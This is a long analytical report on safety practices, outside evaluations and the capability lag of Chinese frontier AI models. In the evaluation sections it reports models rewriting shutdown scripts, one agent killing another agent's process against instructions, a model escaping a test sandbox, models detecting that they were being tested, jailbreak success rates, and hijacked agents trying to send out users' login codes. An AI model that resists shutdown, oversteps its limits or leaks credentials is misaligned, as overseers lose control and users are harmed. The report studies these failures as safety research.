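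Zhang and colleagues would make a frontier safety policy and tests for dangerous abilities a condition of filing. This is practical because it would add to a procedure that companies already go through. The researchers admit that such policies work best against foreseeable and measurable dangers, and that companies may report too little when they check themselves. They point out that Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They take this as a reason to put the commitments into law.

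However, filing may be the wrong place for them, because the agent in Beijing escaped before the company had anything to file. Zhang and colleagues also suggest putting the duty into a future AI law, which could apply as soon as a company starts training or testing a dangerous model.

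## What safety work do Chinese developers do on their most capable models?

Chinese law does not yet require developers to test for dangerous abilities, so their work on this depends mostly on voluntary promises and their own decisions. Zhipu was the first of them to make such a promise internationally, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. It agreed to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, to publish a plan for staying below that level, and not to develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below it.

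### A pledge to test

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance, the state-backed association that later organised the pledge on agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The tests were to include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies also promised to set up a system for managing vulnerabilities and to fix problems promptly.

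The following month, in a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2025) noted a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in China and the United States, even though the two governments had made little progress towards an agreement on frontier AI. The companies made similar promises about testing. But the central idea of the Seoul commitments is that developers name test results that would stop a release, and the Chinese signatories name none in the passages Zhang and colleagues quote.

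An updated version followed in July 2025, at a World AI Conference session convened by CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Five more companies joined. Signatories were now expected to look more closely at how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Companies could satisfy this loose wording in many ways.

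Outsiders cannot easily tell what the signatories have done since. Zhang and colleagues name one company, DeepSeek, that had reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including hacking and the ability to copy themselves. DeepSeek did not publish the results.

### From a threat to a threshold

The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 includes levels at which a developer should stop. It builds on Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law, which says that safety and capability should rise together, and adds red lines and yellow lines. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, based on a concrete scenario in which a model could help cause that outcome.

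The Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains that assessors construct a scenario by describing the environment where the model runs, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. The risk depends on all three, so a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous in a sealed laboratory than on a public website where criminals can use it. After testing the model, the assessors place it in one of three zones.

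| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line, short of the red line | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new model and wants to assess the biological risk. One of the framework's red lines is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The assessors write a scenario in which the environment is a private computer that the company cannot monitor, and the threat is someone with harmful intentions but little laboratory experience. This person would probably fail at the laboratory work alone, so the capability that matters is the model's ability to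 help with it.

The laboratory tests for this by checking whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, what they know about dangerous biology, and how often they refuse to share it. If the model adds little to what the person could learn from a textbook, it is in the green zone and the company can publish it. If its help makes the scenario plausible, it is in the yellow zone. The company could then put the model online with filters and limits on who may use it. Because it could not impose those limits on a downloaded copy, it would have to remove the dangerous knowledge before releasing the weights, or not release them. If further study shows that the model would lower the barriers, the company should stop.

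The laboratory applied the method to 18 Chinese and foreign models in July 2025 and found none in the red zone. But its researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and wrote that they would need more detailed threat modelling to say more. Correct test answers are weak evidence that a model can help a beginner do lab work. A cautious developer would treat such a model as being in the yellow zone until someone settled the question.

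*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), updated five of the seven risk areas, but not biology or chemistry. The researchers tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and put more effort into remedies. One training method reduced how far a model's opinions shifted under persuasion by up to 62 per cent, without making it less capable. Safety reminders were much less effective. Agents that had picked up unsafe habits from their memories and tools largely kept them, and the researchers call the protection superficial. They also found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was flawed. This gives developers a reason to put more effort into cleaning data than into writing instructions.

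The framework is voluntary, and the laboratory has no power over the companies whose models it tests. It also tested models that were already available, so if it had found an open-weight model in the red zone, the advice to suspend deployment would have come too late.

### Taking hacking out of the training data

In the autumn of 2026 several companies announced safety measures for particular models. Moonshot's are the easiest to assess because the company gave figures. In October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly three trillion parameters, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material and from the environments in which the model practises by trial and error. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express'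 *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* notes that nobody had independently verified the results.

If the score is the share of tasks solved, the filtering doubled the model's failures, but the model still solved about four in five tasks. It also did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it, probably because it deliberately kept the model's general coding skills. A model that understands software well can work out a good deal about how to attack it.

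Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit depends on what other models can already do. If an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can publish weights for a more capable model too, up to that level, and stay within the limit.

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, released on 4 November. According to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company trained the model on finding and fixing software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. The division is not clear-cut. IT Home's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* lists "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, among the defensive material that Tencent kept. Defenders need such code to confirm that a flaw is real, but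 attackers can also build on it.

Filtering training data suits open-weight models better than refusal training does, because anyone who removes a model's refusals gains access to the skills they blocked. If the model never learned a skill, an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more work and expertise, though a determined group could still do it.

### Outside testers

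Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November with an 81-page system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and test results. Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks, but she does not name the evaluators or give their findings. Xuanwu and Keen, two of Tencent's own security laboratories, did the cyber audit that IT Home describes and found no obvious risk from offensive abilities. Tencent also said its tests showed that Hy4 could not meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier. These conclusions deserve more confidence the more fully the outside evaluators could check them.

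The card also came three months after Tencent released a preview of Hy4, whose weights anyone can download as well. *Hy4 Preview*, the model's page on Hugging Face, mentions security experts among the staff who helped build its training data. Tencent's statements about filtering concern the final version, so it is unclear whether the preview was trained on the same restricted material.

When Tencent announced the preview in August, it said the model had helped to improve its own training by proposing methods, running experiments and passing the results on to later rounds. The company called this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". Tencent was promoting an early form of what the standards committee TC260 warned of a month later. Uncontrolled AI research is one of the seven risk areas in the Shanghai framework, so a developer following the framework would have tested for this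 danger before release. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie has been more cautious in public, saying that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation.

Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, but gives no result. The filing rules leave out this kind of test, and it goes further than the unpublished in-house tests DeepSeek had reportedly run before. However, an assessor hired by the developer has a reason to avoid offending it. This problem also exists outside China. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades leading developers, complained that external reviewers in the industry were not truly independent.

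In October Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised to control its agents' internet access more tightly. The incident appears to have been minor, but a company that tests whether models can escape needs a test environment that can contain them.

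### Holding something back

Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. The release was under way by 10 September, when Concordia AI's newsletter covered it. A pause between stages gives a developer time to watch for misuse and find faults while it can still change its plans, but it works as a safeguard only if the developer is willing to cancel the next stage. Thorbecke does not say what result would have led Zhipu to cancel a stage.

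Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. When a model runs only on Alibaba's servers, the company can repair its filters, watch for suspicious requests and cut off users. But keeping the model closed is weak evidence of a safety motive, because Alibaba can also charge for access and had commercial reasons for closed models before the safety debates of autumn 2026. Liu and colleagues had already listed an earlier flagship, Qwen3-max, as proprietary in February.

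TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new top-level unit at ByteDance, on the same level as Seed, the company's model research team, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. The unit's head is Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team set up in 2023. The work TechNode lists is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data, and ByteDance would need to do much of this even if it had no interest in safety.

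Combining the two still makes some sense, since Moonshot and Tencent both made their models safer by changing the data. Colville also reported in October that ByteDance was expanding its safety testing. The new department's rank in the company will matter if it can delay a model that Seed wants to release, but TechNode does not report that it has this power.

### About 31 reports for 857 releases

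These announcements are unusual. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Developers published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. She uses the figure to describe Chinese companies' record, but does not name the analysis, explain what counts as a release or a safety report, or give a figure for American companies.

Counting every release could make a large difference to the result. A company that publishes a model in ten sizes and writes a safety report only for the largest would score 10 per cent, even though it has reported on the version that matters most. The period also begins before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such reports, and ends before Moonshot's and Tencent's autumn announcements. A better measure would be the share of each company's most capable models that had a report, year by year, with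 the same figures for American developers.

Still, 3.6 per cent is so low that a different method would probably not show a good record. But the figure covers only published work, so it leaves out unpublished tests and the assessments that companies file with officials.

The Future of Life Institute's index, which allows a rough comparison with Western companies, had no Chinese developer in its top three in December 2025. But the reviewers praised several Chinese practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They thought these rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. They also found that companies' safety practices fell short of new standards such as the European Union's code of practice.

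### Why companies publish so little

Cost is one likely reason. Practical tests of hacking or biology need specialists, computing power and time, and Sunil and Baptista describe competition among Chinese AI companies as cutthroat. Tencent, which produced the 81-page card, is one of China's richest technology companies, which fits this explanation. But Alibaba and ByteDance are rich too, and Moonshot, a much smaller company, could afford to compare its filtered model with an unfiltered one. Cost also does not explain why DeepSeek would run tests and keep the results to itself.

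A shortage of safety staff may add to the problem, though headcounts could be misleading. ByteDance's department could employ many people and still have few who know how to test whether an agent resists shutdown.

A better explanation for DeepSeek's silence is that it fears publishing its models' weaknesses. A company that reports a dangerous ability gives its rivals an argument against it, worries its customers and may attract regulators at home or abroad. ChinAI points out that CAICT withholds the names even of models in which it found high risks, which spares the companies embarrassment and gives them less reason to explain themselves. Silence is becoming less useful, however, because foreign governments now test the same models, and a developer that expects others to publish its model's faults may prefer to describe them first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber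 Capabilities* (2026), for example, reports British and American tests of Moonshot's previous model.

Regulation is probably the main reason Chinese developers rarely publish safety reports. To launch a chatbot, a company must satisfy officials about political content, discrimination and the other risks on the filing list. Showing the public that its model cannot help to build a weapon gains it nothing in that process. The same companies write filing assessments of more than 100 pages, so they can evidently document risk at length when a launch depends on it.

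The export controls proposed on 16 October could change these incentives for hacking capabilities. According to Colville, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at generating and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. A company that wants foreigners to download its models would have good reason to keep them below that level. Moonshot announced its filtering about a week after the draft appeared, but must have decided on it earlier, because the filtering took place during training. It may have anticipated the rules, which were already rumoured in July, or acted on its own concerns.

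Some Chinese commentators doubt that safety reports are worth much. The technology outlet Leikeji describes how American companies turned them into a competition, with increasingly dramatic descriptions of what their models might do, and questions how many exist mainly to win public attention. The suspicion is reasonable, and Chinese companies now have the same temptation. The most useful reports include results that a marketing department would rather leave out. Moonshot's two scores are more useful than Tencent's assurance that its auditors found no obvious risk, because the scores show how much hacking ability remained after the filtering.

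## What have outside tests of Chinese models found?

Outside testers have found that leading Chinese models are less able to do serious damage than the best American ones, but easier to persuade to attempt it. These tests matter because the developers publish few safety results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese model releases and found that only nine had safety results available at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

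### How a risk index works

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The first report covered models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model receives a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests check, for example, whether a model can exploit a software flaw or find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Safety tests check whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it is honest, and whether it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its refusals. The risk index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score.

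A simple index of this kind multiplies a model's capability by the share of safety points it fails to earn. The formula and the scores in this table are only illustrative.

| Model | Capability (of 100) | Safety (of 100) | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 40 | 70 | 40 × 0.30 | 12 |
| New model, same safeguards | 60 | 70 | 60 × 0.30 | 18 |
| New model, better safeguards | 60 | 80 | 60 × 0.20 | 12 |

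The new model in the second row refuses just as often as the old one, but its risk is 50 per cent higher because each failure gives the user more help. To bring the risk back to 12, the developer has to cut the model's safety failures by a third.

Many real developers had not done this. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. Over the year, the highest index on record rose by 31 per cent in hacking, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. This record can never fall, and a single careless developer can raise it, so these figures describe the worst models rather than the typical one.

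The riskier models came from both China and the United States. Risk stayed low in every area for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of Shanghai developer MiniMax, it rose early and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan showed a steep rise in biology risk, while the sharp rise in loss-of-control risk was in an American model, Elon Musk's Grok.

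A safety score also depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40 per cent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the prompts, but on another set only 15 per cent did. The jailbreak test used 31 attack methods, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported results for early 2026 showing that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is the easier problem. A developer can train a model on examples of requests to refuse and put a filter in front of it, but has no equally simple remedy for a model that misrepresents what it is doing.

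In July 2026 Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference. Concordia reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The first report had shown a much smaller change, of 17 to 50 per cent. But if Concordia also changed its tests or scale, the two sets of figures are not comparable, and the new method would account for some of the rise.

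### Jailbreaks work well on Chinese models

In 2025, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When given jailbreak prompts that were already public, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other forbidden tasks in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, against 5 to 12 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. When CAISI tried to hijack agents, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out the one-time codes that protect a user's accounts in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for the American models.

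CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, but it presumably tested GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 through their developers' services, because those models' weights are secret. The services may add filters, which would weaken the comparison. However, one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. If its result was within the 5 to 12 per cent range, filters cannot explain most of the gap.

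In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek's next-generation model, V4 Pro, for the research group FAR.AI. In *Security Stress Test*, they judged its safeguards brittle too, based on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test the August version of V4 Pro for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the model as substantially safer than its April predecessor. But when the testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails around the model raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Cloud companies can add such guardrails to their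 services, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

Chinese state testers have found a similar weakness. In 2025 CAICT assessed 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". AI Safety in China reports that testers without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of the time when faced with advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

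CAICT tested no foreign models alongside these, so readers cannot judge from the figures whether 32.7 per cent is unusually bad. The percentages are also a poor guide to how dangerous the code was. A working script that floods a website with traffic is a much smaller threat than a program that takes over a hospital's network.

CAICT scheduled its 2026 round of tests for June and July and promised certificates and published results, according to ChinAI (2026). The tests cover subjects ranging from AI smartphones to how independently AI systems write code. Companies choose whether to take part, so one that expects a poor result can skip them. A list of certificates would then make the industry look safer than it is.

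### What Kimi K3 can do to a network

The most detailed government test of a Chinese model's hacking ability is the joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. They used two kinds of task. In the first, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The task covers 41 such flaws, and the model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choice on the target's machine, which gives an attacker control.

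Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on this benchmark. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the last stage, which the strongest models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The second task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network.

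The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a way through. PACEbench, a test by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions, adds some of the missing obstacles, including real defences such as web application firewalls. In late 2025 none of the seven models they tested could get past those defences, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. The British and American result does not refute this, since K3 faced no such defences. But the conclusion looks dated now that an open-weight model can complete a 32-step attack even once in ten attempts.

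K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models to measure the most each model could do, so the published scores compare abilities. A criminal using the public version of an American model would face the filters that the testers switched off, but one who downloaded K3 would have much the same model they tested.

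The two institutes call their results preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the browser benchmark. In August, K3 also got past the limits of a test environment at the British institute.

### Rewriting the shutdown script

TC260's September 2026 framework cited industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down. Two Beijing groups have since published similar findings about DeepSeek's models.

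Concordia found that V4 Pro rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without additional guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Fangcun AI, a safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a smaller and newer model, V4.1 Flash, in October. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

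The drop to 2 per cent suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its work and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. Fangcun's researchers interpreted it similarly, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". The drop also suggests a simple precaution, since an operator can add the instruction to every task.

However, the same model did not always follow explicit instructions. In a long-running task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere with that program. This is a familiar kind of failure, and it would worry any company that runs several agents on one server.

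Both groups caution that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and Concordia saw this frequently in the shutdown test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, in which case the true figure is above 40 per cent. The true figure could also be lower, because the model may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve but leave a real one alone.

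Concordia's other findings on loss of control are more reassuring. V4 Pro showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. A model that resists shutdown but cannot copy itself elsewhere is still fairly easy to stop, because somebody can turn off the machine it runs on.

DeepSeek is probably not unusual. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Tong, Zhao and colleagues, including Zeng Yi, tested more than twenty leading models and found weaknesses in most areas, notably in how agents behave when acting on their own. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, likewise said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that his company wanted to draw attention to problems common to large models, not faults specific to DeepSeek.

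### The same tests on Chinese and American models

The first three rows of the table come from CAISI's 2025 tests, as TechRepublic reports them, and the rest come from the British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

| What the testers measured | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered after a public jailbreak | DeepSeek: 95–100% | 5–12% |
| Hijacked agent tries to send out login codes | DeepSeek R1: 37% | 4% |
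| Answers that repeat misleading official Chinese claims | DeepSeek V3.1: 5% in English, 12% in Chinese | 2–3% |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, average of the strongest models |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Kimi K3: step 17 | Step 28.5, average of the strongest models |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | 7, best model |

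The Chinese models did worse in the first three rows, which measure how a model responds to abuse or to political questions. The American models were more dangerous in the other three, which measure the damage a model could do. How a risk index should weigh the two depends on who is using the model. A skilled group that could get round an American company's filters would gain more from the American model. An amateur may get more use from a weaker model that refuses nothing than from a stronger one that blocks the request.

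Concordia's comparison also found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities weaker than those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas. The tests included OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. V4 Pro was clearly worse than the other models at declining to persuade people on harmful topics.

The first three rows are more than a year old, and the gap in safeguards has probably narrowed since. Fangcun found that V4.1 approached or matched leading closed models in several areas of safety. It is less likely that the gap has disappeared, given how far V4 Pro's scores fell under determined attack.

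### Why testers reach different verdicts

Over about six months in 2026, outside testers variously described DeepSeek's safeguards as brittle, substantially improved, and in some respects close to the best in the world. These assessments differ partly because the testers examined different models. DeepSeek replaced its versions every few months, and each result applies only to the version tested. FAR.AI published its results in May, when the April version of V4 Pro was current. Concordia tested the August version, and Fangcun tested another model, from October.

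Results also depend on how testers access a model. Concordia's shutdown figures for the same model were 40 per cent without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. The lower figure is more useful to a business buying a guarded service. Governments worried about how people use downloaded copies will find the higher figure more relevant, though it may be too low if people retrain the model to remove its refusals.

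The language of the prompts can change a result just as much. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading official claims more than twice as often in Chinese as in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a fault. CAISI criticised DeepSeek's models for repeating the official Chinese line. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that R1 writes out while working towards an answer, found that 6 per cent of it touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". An American evaluator would hardly count it as a safety problem, and might well prefer a model that considered such subjects openly.

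Each tester has its own interests. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used its 2025 results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests fall under a government plan that also tracks how widely other countries adopt Chinese models. For its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. It included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and V4 did worse on some of these than DeepSeek's own results would suggest.

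CAICT answers to a ministry that wants Chinese AI to succeed, and it depends on companies' willingness to take part. DeepSeek paid Concordia, but they agreed on the fee beforehand and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings. Concordia reported that DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts, which is a good sign that the arrangement worked. Fangcun received no funding or special access from DeepSeek, but it had helped review Tencent's competing model Hy4 with the Israeli-American company Alice, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia had also worked with Zhipu in September on the risks of Zhipu's open-weight models. China has few specialists in this kind of testing, so they are likely to judge their clients' rivals.

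The jailbreak finding is the best supported, because testers with opposing interests agree on it. An American government centre might want Chinese models to look unsafe, while a Chinese ministry's testing body would rather they did not. The shutdown results are less well supported, because they come from two groups in one city, which tested one company's models and could not rule out that the models had detected the test.

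Open weights could help settle that question. Li points out that outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. Researchers with the weights could look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. But both Fangcun and Concordia tested DeepSeek's models through an online interface, where they could see only what the models wrote and did.

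## How far are Chinese models behind the American frontier?

Most tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap in computing power is much wider, at nearly two years of growth if leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder are accurate. The lag on tests matters for safety because Chinese developers publish their models' weights. After an American company releases a model with a dangerous ability, the lag is roughly how long it takes before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The computing gap is a better guide to whether Chinese companies can keep up.

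### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. The figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from the two institutes' joint assessment, cited by Uren (2026) in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*. The last row of the table comes from leaked minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting, which Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

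| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | V4 Pro on a combined measure of capability | About 8 months |
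| UK AISI and CAISI, in Uren | Kimi K3 on hacking tasks | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek, in Zhang | DeepSeek and the leading American companies, by its own judgement | 12 to 18 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from how testers convert scores into months of lag. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model seldom matches an earlier American score exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in September, after American models scored 148 in January and 152 in May. Counting from the January model gives a lag of eight months, and counting from the May model gives four. A line drawn between the two American scores reaches 150 in March, which gives six. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes these three methods and prefers fitted lines.

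Epoch AI's four-month figure also depends on this choice. The open-weight models were 8 points behind, and Epoch finds the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the gap is about seven months. The two figures may differ because the frontier rose faster than usual in early 2026, or in jumps, so that an open model could match an American one from four months earlier and still be far below the newest. The four-month figure also covers open-weight models from any country. The best of them are Chinese, but the figure leaves out models that Chinese companies keep closed.

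The two results for V4 Pro are closer than they seem. UK AISI placed the model between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. V4 Pro came out in April 2026, so it was five to eight months behind. GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the Chinese models were catching up on these tasks. Clark adds that the gap is somewhat longer on simulated network attacks, which require a model to keep working through many steps.

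The estimate that Kimi K3 lags by six months is less certain, because the institutes could run only some of their tests. On other measures, K3 hardly lagged. When Moonshot released it in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) on the leaderboard Arena. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. Until then, American leaders and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But a leaderboard for coding and text is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network, and K3's hacking results did not support Axios' headline.

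Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. Such a percentage can also mislead, because two models that answer most of a test's questions correctly may have similar scores but differ greatly on harder work.

DeepSeek's estimate of the gap is the longest, which is surprising for a company talking to investors. One explanation is that it was raising money for chips, and a large gap caused by a chip shortage is a good reason to buy more. The company told the investors it hoped to narrow the gap to three to six months. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng put the gap for the whole Chinese industry at six to 18 months (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

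On the best reading of the 2026 tests, Chinese models are six to eight months behind the American frontier in general ability. The gap is smaller for everyday coding and probably larger for difficult hacking. The estimates in the table don't cover Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro or the final version of Tencent's Hy4, which came out in October and November.

### Where the "5 per cent" comes from

The best-known figure for the computing gap comes from the same meeting. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had used about a twentieth of the computing power of leading American companies to achieve comparable results. When Zhang wrote about the minutes, neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that they were genuine.

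The figure of a twentieth in the minutes compares one Chinese company with its American rivals, so it doesn't show that China has 5 per cent of America's computing power. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have chips of their own. A national figure would also not show how thinly China spreads its chips among companies. In a partial English translation published by The Low Down, Liang says that far too many Chinese companies are building general-purpose models, while the United States has perhaps three.

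The financial site Gelonghui carries a more detailed Chinese transcript of the meeting, with a warning that it is unconfirmed. In it, Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. The minutes contain the same number, but both documents describe the same meeting, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

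An H100, the best-known chip in the series, can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 30 per cent of that speed, 20,000 of them would perform roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, enough training compute for China's draft export rules to class a model as frontier. DeepSeek could not use its whole fleet this way, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

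Liang believes that the largest American models have about 800 billion active parameters (those used to process any one piece of text) and that Chinese models have tens of billions. American developers generally keep such numbers secret, so his figure for their models is presumably a guess. He says DeepSeek would need 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950s to train a model that large. Huawei had set aside about 16,000 chips for DeepSeek, or 8 per cent of the 200,000.

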